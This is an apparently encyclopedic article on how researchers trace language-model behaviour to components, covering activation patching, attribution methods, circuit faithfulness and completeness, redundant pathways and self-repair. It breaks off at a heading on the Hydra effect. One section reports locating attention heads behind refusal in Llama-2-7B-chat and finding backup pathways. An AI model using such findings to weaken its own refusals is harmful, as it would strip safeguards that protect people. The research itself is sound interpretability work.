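# Limits of causal localization in language models: redundant pathways, entangled concepts and selectivity

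## How a behaviour is traced to parts of a language model

Causal localization is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. The behaviour may be narrow, such as completing a sentence with the right name, or broad, such as refusing a harmful request. A researcher changes the activity of one part while the model runs, measures how the output changes, and repeats this across the model until a small set of parts accounts for most of the effect. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers use the results to explain models and to alter them, and both uses assume that the parts they found do produce the behaviour.

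### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so at any depth it is the original token vector plus the output of every earlier layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The residual stream does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to one another only through it.

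Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can copy information from a name near the start. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks of units called neurons) process information within a single position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A further function turns the full set of logits into probabilities.

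The additions are what make localization practical. If $z_u$ is the output of component $u$, then the input to a later component $v$ is

$$\sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u ,$$

and a researcher can replace one term of this sum and leave the others alone. Each term is an edge from $u$ to $v$, and since nothing drops out of the sum unless a later component cancels it, every component has an edge to every component downstream, including those many layers away. The result is a graph with components as nodes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

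The graph represents the model's arithmetic exactly, apart from some rescaling between layers. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes, and the choice matters a good deal. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts individual MLP neurons. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, trained a substitute for the MLP neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The substitute has 30 million learned features, which are rarely active, and many of them match a concept that a person can name.

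### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output from the sum to see what breaks. The output is usually replaced in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, but zero has no special meaning inside the model, and later components may depend on the average value of what they normally receive. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results and instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of texts. This removes whatever varies across the set, such as which name appears, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that a name appears at all. Resampled ablation substitutes the component's output on one other specific input, so the replacement is always a value the component can produce.

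Resampled ablation is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second clause to "Mary gave the bag to", which makes "John" the right answer. The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

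1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the residual stream with the saved clean value, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat for every layer and every position.

Suppose the clean run gives +3, the corrupted run −3 and a patched run +1.5. The patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points between the clean and corrupted runs, or 75%. In Nanda's sweep, the patches that worked in the early layers were at the second mention of the subject, the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final word of the prompt. No other position mattered much, which suggests a fairly direct route from the repeated name to the answer.

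The sweep locates only what differs between the two prompts, so any localization depends on which prompts were chosen for comparison. Both prompts here are in English, contain two names and call for a name next, so the components that handle those features behave identically in the two runs and do not show up. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same words in Italian finds where the model stores the language of the text, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark.

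The result of a patch also depends on the measure used. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because each component adds to the residual stream, and so changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. The same +2 on a logit, however, can raise a word's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts, and the last word of the subject looked much more important under probability than under logit difference. But the logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that answer's logit and can look like a partial repair.

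Patching can also run in the other direction. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. In their made-up example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt is random words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron restores it, but denoising the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

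A null result from denoising does not show that a component lacks relevant information. The Nobel head carries half of what the neuron needs, yet restoring it alone leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents patching to non-experts, gives the common but mistaken reading that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. A positive result can also mislead. The neuron is sufficient because its saved value already contains the results of everything upstream of it, so a researcher who stopped there would find one stage of the mechanism and miss the rest.

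### Attribution in place of exhaustive patching

Each patch requires a full run of the model. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, testing each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, and testing neurons or edges takes many more. Nanda instead estimates the effects of all the patches at once from a gradient. The gradient of the measure with respect to an activation is the rate at which the measure changes as that activation changes, and one backward pass computes it for every activation. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the activation's clean and corrupted values gives an estimate of the patch's effect. Estimating every patch this way takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, which Nanda says reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 in this case.

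The estimate treats the model as linear around the point where the gradient is taken. Nanda says it is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real patching. For this purpose, he considers a missed component worse than a false alarm, because nobody goes back to check what the method passed over. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways in which the approximation fails and assigns little importance to components that matter. Even so, Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, report that the edge version of the method, edge attribution patching (EAP), did better than earlier automated methods, which relied on real patches.

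One source of error is saturation. Take a measure that rises with an activation $a$ until $a = 1$ and is flat from there on. On the clean input $a = 3$, on the corrupted input $a = 0$, and so a real patch lowers the measure from 1 to 0. The gradient at the clean input, however, is zero, and EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues correct for this with integrated gradients, a technique that earlier researchers devised for scoring input words. Instead of taking the gradient at one point, they average it over $m$ points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ under their method, EAP-IG, is

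$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted input, $e$ and $e'$ are the token vectors of the two inputs, $L$ is the measure with its sign reversed, and the derivative is taken with respect to the input of $v$. In the toy case, if $a$ changes linearly with the input, its values at five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2. Multiplying this by the change in $a$ of −3 gives −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the estimate is rough, but the edge is no longer missed, and using more points brings the estimate closer. Hanna and colleagues found that five points were enough in practice.

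They compared EAP, EAP-IG and real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG improved on EAP most clearly in subject–verb agreement, where the edges EAP selected did not reproduce the behaviour at all until the selection reached 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to one essential edge, from the input to the first MLP block. On the task with John and Mary, both gradient methods did worse than real patching. Measured by logit difference, they levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while real patching quickly passed 80%. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark for interpretability methods, places attribution among the best ways of finding the components behind a task. Like patching, attribution depends on a chosen contrast, since, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt that lines up with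 the clean one.

### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections, or edges, between them that is said to produce a given behaviour. Researchers turn a list of scores into a circuit by choosing a cutoff. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that recover at least 85% of its performance. The best-known circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found for the John-and-Mary task, which they call indirect object identification. GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of their sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. They attribute this to 26 attention heads that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

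Researchers hold such a claim to several standards. Necessity asks whether removing the circuit harms the behaviour. Removing anything harms a model somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of other components, equal in number and of the same types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}} .$$

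If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 10% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.75.

Sufficiency asks the reverse, whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, and faithfulness puts a number on it. One ablates everything outside the circuit and measures what is left. With $m$ as the measure, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated, Mueller and colleagues define it as

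$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

so that 0 means the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means it matches the model. Wang and colleagues use the plain difference instead. Their circuit falls 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, which they report as 87% of its performance.

A score like this can depend heavily on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, seemingly reasonable changes to the method often changed the score significantly. It is also unclear what the score should measure. Some heads work against the right answer, such as two that Wang and colleagues found, which push down the name that other heads push up. A circuit that omits such heads can match or outperform the full model while misdescribing how the model works. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, one that rewards circuits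 for high performance and one that penalises any departure from the model's own performance, in either direction. The second is surely the better choice for explaining the model.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary components. To test each head, Wang and colleagues look for a set of other heads in the circuit whose removal makes that head affect the result. They remove the other heads first because a head may have little effect while others are doing the same job. All 26 heads passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference. Mueller and colleagues instead measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, so a method scores well if it finds good circuits that are small. Neither test establishes that a circuit is the smallest possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim this.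 A separate criterion, completeness, requires the circuit to include every component that contributes, and is harder to test.

### Steering, editing and what a localization is for

Once researchers have found a location, they can intervene on it, for example by steering, which changes activations while the model runs. The simplest form replaces the residual stream $h$ at a chosen layer with $h + \alpha v$, where the vector $v$ represents a concept and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice of $v$ is the average activation on prompts that have the concept minus the average on prompts that lack it. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the concept.

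Lindsey and colleagues steer with learned features instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and their graph of the features involved suggested that the model goes through an intermediate step for Texas. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a parallel prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". They also intervened on refusal. They describe those results as consistent with earlier work that found a single direction in activation space behind refusal, although they suspect that the direction may represent harm in general more than refusal itself.

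Weight editing makes the change permanent. The weights are the stored numbers that determine what each component computes, so editing them affects every later prompt without intervention at run time. Some edits are equivalent to steering. For example, adding a fixed vector to the constant term in an MLP block's output has exactly the same effect as steering with that vector at that point on every later input. Researchers often use localization to choose where to edit. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which is about changing the facts a model has stored, uses EAP-IG to find the subgraph responsible for a behaviour before editing.

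People want three distinct things from a localization result, the first of which is an explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say a mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities inside the model, trace a causal chain step by step, and make falsifiable predictions. They rightly treat usefulness on a further task as a separate virtue, since a vector may steer a model well even if nobody knows why.

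A circuit can also be used to predict how a model will behave, above all when components fail or are removed. Wang and colleagues tried a related test with altered prompts. If the circuit discards whichever name occurs twice, the model should choose the wrong name more often when a prompt repeats both names. It ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of such prompts, against 0.7% of unaltered prompts and 0.4% of those where the added sentence repeated only the subject. They concede that one could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that some heads behaved on them in ways their analysis did not cover.

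The last use is finding a place to edit, and only this use requires that the parts found do little else. If the heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick "Mary" also help with punctuation, an explanation of how it picks "Mary" is no worse, but an edit to those heads is worse because it can also affect punctuation.

In practice the uses run together, and the reasoning that joins them goes roughly like this:

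1. Ablating a small set of components destroys the behaviour.
2. With everything else ablated, the set still produces most of the behaviour.
3. So the set is the mechanism behind the behaviour.
4. So intervening on the set will change that behaviour and little else.

The first two lines are measurements, and they are reliable enough for many published circuits. The third line also requires completeness, because a set of components can be faithful even when another route to the same output lies outside it. The fourth requires selectivity, meaning a large effect on the target compared with the effect on everything else, which can't be established by measuring the target task alone.

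## Why redundant pathways make a circuit incomplete

A model has redundancy for a behaviour when two or more of its pathways can each produce the behaviour without the others. A circuit that includes only one of them may match the model's output exactly, but someone relying on it would wrongly expect the behaviour to stop if that pathway failed. In joint causation, by contrast, the behaviour depends on two parts together and stops if either is missing. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, distinguish circuits that are sufficient but not necessary, because they duplicate another circuit's work, from circuits that are necessary but not sufficient, because they perform one indispensable step.

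### Either part, or both parts

Suppose components A and B can each be on or off, and the output is 1 if at least one is on and 0 otherwise. Both are on for the clean input. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on, but ablating both changes it to 0. In the corrupted run, both are off and the output is 0. Restoring either one changes it back to 1.

If the output instead requires both A and B, the single-component results reverse. Ablating either takes the output to 0, and restoring only one in the corrupted run does nothing because the other is still off. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to show that noising finds both parts of an AND but misses both parts of an OR, while denoising does the opposite. This matters because most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, as Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in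 Language Models* (2025).

Adding up the effects of single ablations also gives the wrong total. Ablating both parts lowers the output by 1 in either case, but the single effects add up to 0 in the OR case and 2 in the AND case. Testing one site at a time therefore undercounts redundant heads and overcounts heads that act together. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this bias in their own work, *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, which traced how a model determines what a pronoun refers to.

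Chen and colleagues add a third case, in which each part contributes its own share of the output and both noising and denoising find every part. They sorted the edges of GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task into the three kinds by which procedure found them. The edges into an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, while the edges into an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions. This is expected if the OR gates join interchangeable pathways. They also report that removing a single OR edge barely changed the output, but this nearly follows from how they sorted the edges, since they classed an edge as OR because noising had missed it.

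An automated search can keep one of two redundant parts. If it tests components one at a time and leaves each apparently useless one ablated, it discards whichever part it tests first, finds that the other now matters, and keeps it. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful and smaller than one with both parts. Because researchers usually prefer smaller circuits, they would rate this one higher even though it is missing half the mechanism.

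### What attribution reports

Let the output be $y = \min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of A and B. When $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, this is the OR example, but it is also defined for values in between, so it has a gradient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a small network whose output is also capped at 1 to show that ablation and gradients can both miss the contributions of redundant inputs.

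On the clean input $a = b = 1$, so $a + b = 2$, which is well past the point where the output stops rising. A small change to either activation makes no difference, so the gradient and the attribution are zero for both. In the saturation example of the previous section, a real patch showed a large effect that the gradient had missed. Here the gradient correctly estimates that ablating A alone has no effect, so the usual safeguard of checking the estimate against real patches would only confirm it.

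Integrated gradients does better. At a fraction $t$ of the way from $a = b = 0$ to $a = b = 1$, both activations equal $t$, and the output is $\min(1, 2t)$, which rises until $t = 0.5$ and is flat from there on. The derivative with respect to $a$ is therefore 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, and averaging it over the line gives A a score of

$$(1 - 0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=b=t}\,dt = 0.5 .$$

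B gets the same score, so both redundant components show up, but the score doesn't indicate whether they are redundant. The table compares the OR function with an AND function and a plain average on the same inputs.

| | OR: $\min(1, a+b)$ | AND: $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | Average: $(a+b)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from ablating one part | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Change from ablating both parts | −1 | −1 | −1 |
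| Change from restoring one part in the corrupted run | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Gradient on the clean input, per part | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient on the corrupted input, per part | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, per part | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The identical scores in the last row follow from two properties that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, prove for integrated gradients. The scores of all inputs add up to the total change in the output, and inputs that play the same role and have the same values get the same score. The total change is 1 in all three columns and the two parts are interchangeable, so each must get half. (Sundararajan and colleagues call the first property completeness, but it has nothing to do with whether a circuit is complete.)

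A score of 0.5 thus identifies A as a candidate, but researchers have to ablate and restore A to learn how it combines with B. Each component's score also shrinks as the number of interchangeable components grows. If ten of them could each raise the output to 1, each would score only 0.1, and a cutoff that includes the single component responsible for another step might exclude all ten.

### The completeness test

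Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to deal with this problem. Let $F(X)$ be the average logit difference when the components in $X$ work normally and every other component is ablated, with $M$ for the whole model and $C$ for the circuit. The circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of $C$, the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

is small. In other words, if one breaks the same parts in the circuit and in the full model, the two should still behave alike. When $K$ is empty, nothing is broken and the score is just the gap between circuit and model that measures faithfulness.

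We can apply the test to the OR example, using the output in place of the logit difference and a circuit that contains only A. With $K$ empty, the circuit and the model both give 1, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. With $K = \{A\}$, the circuit is left with nothing and gives 0, but the model still has B and gives 1. The incompleteness score is 1, the worst possible. A circuit that contains both A and B scores 0 for every choice of $K$. The test is unnecessary for an AND, because a circuit with only one of its parts gives 0 even when $K$ is empty, and so fails on faithfulness.

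A simpler test would have caught this omission. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model, and the necessity score in the previous section works in much the same way. Removing A leaves the output at 1, so A cannot be the whole mechanism. But this test fails when the redundant pathways share a component. Suppose the output requires a third component, S, along with at least one of A and B, and a researcher proposes the circuit {S, A}.

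- The circuit alone gives 1, so it is sufficient.
- The model without S and A gives 0, so the circuit is necessary.
- With $K = \{A\}$, the circuit has only S and gives 0, while the model has S and B and gives 1.

The circuit passes both standard tests even though it leaves out B. Only the third comparison reveals the omission, and a researcher would have to think to make it.

This limits what one can conclude from a failed search for backups. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced how four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B, distinguish living from non-living things. As a check, the study removed every edge of the circuit it had found and searched the rest of the model again with EAP-IG. The best circuit in what remained had a faithfulness of 0.0004. This is good evidence against a second, fully separate circuit, but much weaker evidence against an alternative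 pathway that runs partly through the first circuit, because removing S disables B as well as A.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The test came from a surprising result that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 while working on the John-and-Mary task. Their circuit has three steps, each carried out by a different group of heads. At the second "John", one group detects that the name has occurred before. A second group, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carries this information to the last word of the prompt. There, it causes a third group, the name-mover heads, to attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

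Most of the groups had several members, which suggested some redundancy. To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. When they repeated their search on the ablated model, they found other heads that now had a direct effect on the output. They called the eight strongest "backup name-mover heads". These heads do not normally move the name but start to when the regular name movers are ablated, which is a case of self-repair.

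Only four of the eight backups behaved much like name movers in the undamaged model. Two others attended equally to both names, one mostly copied the subject, and one seemed to keep track of the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues think that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant modules, but that redundancy is more likely to appear when studying a narrow part of the model's behavior. This seems right, because heads that do different jobs across all text can do the same job on fifteen sentence templates about one person giving something to another.

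The episode also showed that a circuit's faithfulness can reveal little about its completeness. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one that has the regular name movers but leaves out both the backups and the two heads that push against the right answer. The naive circuit came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit. Someone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the naive circuit, which could not have been used to predict the result of the ablation that led to the discovery of the backups.

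On completeness the order reversed, at least under the easier versions of the test. Since they could not try every subset $K$, Wang and colleagues used three ways of picking them:

- Ten subsets drawn at random. The fuller circuit had low incompleteness scores on all of them.
- Whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers. The fuller circuit again had low scores. The naive circuit did badly on both this and the random subsets, because the damaged model kept working much better than the damaged circuit.
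- Ten subsets built up head by head, each time adding whichever head raised the incompleteness score most. The fuller circuit now scored as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the naive circuit did about as badly.

Even the circuit that includes the backup heads is incomplete. Most of the subsets that revealed this mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the heads had in common. They mention the remaining gaps in their abstract. They had no estimate of how bad the worst subset is, because this kind of search can find bad cases but cannot rule out worse ones.

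### Overdetermined and pre-empted causes

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that such failures come from the counterfactual theory of causation, which interpretability research takes for granted. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. The theory goes back to David Hume, and David Lewis made it precise in 1973. Researchers apply it directly when they ablate a component and look for a change in the output. Philosophers have long known of cases that the theory handles badly, and Mueller shows that two of them have counterparts in neural networks.

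In overdetermination, several causes act at the same time and each would have been enough. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle together and shatter it. The bottle would still have shattered if either rock had been missing, so the test identifies neither throw as a cause. The OR example has the same structure. Mueller describes how this could arise between components with different jobs. One neuron might detect geographical terms and another political terms, and either could activate a third that predicts the names of countries. On questions that contain both kinds of term, neither of the first two neurons would seem to matter.

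In pre-emption, one cause acts first and prevents the other from having any effect. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, but his would have broken it if she had not thrown. Mueller gives backup name movers as an example in language models. He writes that simple ablation would find the first cause and miss the second. However, it finds the first only if the backup is weaker than the original, because a backup that compensated perfectly would hide both. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by patching only the direct route from each head to the output, so that later heads could not respond.

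Attribution is especially likely to miss backups in cases of pre-emption. If a backup is idle on both the clean and the corrupted input, its activation is the same on both, so its attribution score is zero, even with integrated gradients.

Mueller considers the objection that a faster search is worth missing a few components. He answers that the omissions may not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, circuits will systematically leave out the more redundant kinds, and nobody will know which those are. Another objection is that these puzzles concern yes-or-no causes, whereas a component in a network can contribute to any degree. Mueller replies that researchers apply a cutoff to the degrees and end up with a yes-or-no list anyway, and that redundant components can still have tiny individual effects. Both replies are reasonable, but they do not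 establish how often the problem occurs.

The evidence that language models contain redundant pathways is mixed. Mueller takes redundancy to be common because researchers can shrink models considerably with little loss of performance. This could equally mean that some components do nothing useful. He also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up. In that case, removing any one of them makes a measurable difference, so ablation finds it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence of parallel pathways that write the same answer at the same time while a model reasons step by step, but one would still need to know whether their contributions saturate or add up.

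Mueller wants to keep the counterfactual theory. Unlike historians and epidemiologists, researchers who study networks can set any component to any value, so they can test components jointly. Ablating A and B together reveals an effect that does not appear when either is ablated alone. With pre-emption, the starting point is fairly clear. Researchers can ablate the components they have found and search again, as Wang and colleagues did. Overdetermination has no such starting point, so Mueller recommends using more varied inputs and activating components that are off, as well as ablating those that are on. This extends Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use both noising and denoising.

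Chen and colleagues compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by noising and denoising together, on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Each comparison used circuits with the same number of edges, from 100 to 5,000. Removing the circuits from the combined method did more damage to the model, so those circuits had captured more of what the model relied on. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching. This is expected, because edge attribution patching gives OR edges a score of zero. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that theirs are better.

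Using both noising and denoising does not always remove the need for joint tests. Suppose the output is 1 when either of two pairs, A₁ and A₂ or B₁ and B₂, is fully on. Noising any one of the four components changes nothing, because the other pair still works. Denoising any one in a corrupted run changes nothing either, because its partner is still off. Only an intervention on at least two components at once can change the output.

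### Why nobody tests every subset

The number of subsets doubles with each added component. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets. Testing each subset requires running both the damaged circuit and the damaged model on a sample of prompts, and they call testing them all intractable. Searching without a known circuit is even harder, because it has to consider all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which form about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

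Limiting the size of the subsets helps only when the redundant group is small. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, which is a manageable number to test. But the three name movers and eight backups form a group of eleven, and there are about $9 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose eleven heads. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 years. For edges, even testing pairs takes a lot of compute, since the model's 32,491 edges form more than 500 million pairs.

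Researchers can test every subset of neurons if they first narrow the candidates to a small set. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons per question and tested all 4,096 subsets, in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The questions took two steps to answer. One leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar, so the right answer is "Scar". Patching the 12 neurons with their activations from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", usually made the model prefer "Simba", while patching 12 random neurons never did.

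The full group was rarely necessary. In the *Lion King* case, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions on which the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less sure of its original answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results.

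This looks like an OR, but the effects on the logits were close to additive, with each subset's effect somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. A sum can behave like an OR when there is a threshold. If either of two sets of four neurons can push the model just past the point where it changes its answer, then either set is enough, even though every neuron contributes measurably to the logits. Whether we find redundancy may therefore depend on whether we count changed answers or measure logits.

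Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their individual effects, half of them measured and half estimated from gradients. This selection would exclude any neuron whose individual effect is zero because others compensate for it, and testing every subset of the 12 would not find it. The same problem affects any method that scores components individually and then tests only combinations of the highest scorers.

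### Refusal in Llama-2-7B-chat

Refusal of harmful requests is a practical example. *Refusal mechanisms*, a report of early experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, used sixteen harmful and sixteen harmless requests that differed only in the object the user wanted to make. The researchers measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the reply. They then copied activations from runs on harmful requests into runs on harmless ones to find the components that would make the model refuse.

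Six attention heads stood out. When the researchers copied over only these heads' activations, at a single position in the prompt, the model offered to help with a pie but warned that it could not provide a recipe with illegal ingredients. When they doubled the heads' contribution, the model refused to explain how to make a pie, a quilt or a website. It also refused to help with a teddy bear, saying that one should not create living beings. The model still correctly identified what the user had asked for, so the heads seem to have changed little besides its assessment of the request.

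Those results show that the six heads are sufficient to induce refusal, with two qualifications. The clear refusals needed twice the normal activation, more than the heads supplied on the harmful requests themselves. The rest of the model was also working normally throughout, and as Chang and Bergen point out, a circuit tested inside an intact model may rely on steps that other parts perform. This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than if the six heads induced refusal with everything else ablated.

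When a reader asked whether the heads were also necessary, the researchers replied that they had tested this and that the model still strongly refused harmful requests without the heads' contribution. They concluded that other pathways can trigger refusal. As in the OR example, restoring the heads produces the behaviour, but removing them does not end it. In the completeness test, if both the circuit and $K$ are the six heads, removing $K$ leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model without those heads still refuses.

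The evidence is thin because it comes from one model and one kind of harmful request, and the result on necessity appears only in a reply to a comment, without figures. It still refutes the claim that these heads are the refusal mechanism, because that takes only one clear case in which they are not necessary. The researchers did not identify the other pathways, and their experiments cannot distinguish pathways that were always active from ones that became active only when the six heads were disabled.

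## How a model repairs itself when a part is removed

Self-repair occurs when ablating an earlier component changes the outputs of later components in a way that partly restores the model's output. It differs from the redundancy in the OR example, where B sends the same signal whether or not A is present. To find out which of the two kept Llama-2-7B-chat refusing without its six heads, one would compare the other components' outputs with the six heads working and with them ablated. A redundant pathway would have much the same output in both runs.

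The size of an ablation's effect alone can't show whether a model has repaired itself. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases that respond to patching and ablation as the OR example does. The results look just like self-repair, although the constructed cases have no repair mechanism.

### Direct and total effect

Researchers detect self-repair by comparing two measures of a component's importance. After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, a step known as normalization. It then computes each token's logit as the dot product of the result with a fixed vector for that token. Since the stream is a sum of outputs, the logit of the right answer is also a sum, with one term per component (plus a constant). The term for component $i$ is its direct effect,

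$$\text{DE}_i = \frac{w \cdot z_i}{S},$$

where $z_i$ is the component's output, $w$ is the vector for the answer, and $S$ is the normalization factor in the intact run. The direct effect leaves out anything the component contributes by passing information to later components.

The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when one ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute. One would expect it to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation removes the component's own term and may also disrupt later components that relied on it. If it is smaller, something downstream has made up part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

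$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

In one example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, which ablation reduces to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair can also be negative for a helpful head, which means later components did worse without it.

This comparison works only for components that contribute directly to the answer. A head that matters only because later heads use its output has a direct effect near zero, so there is no expected fall to compare with the actual one. Most of what researchers know about self-repair therefore concerns the middle and late layers.

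### The Hydra effect

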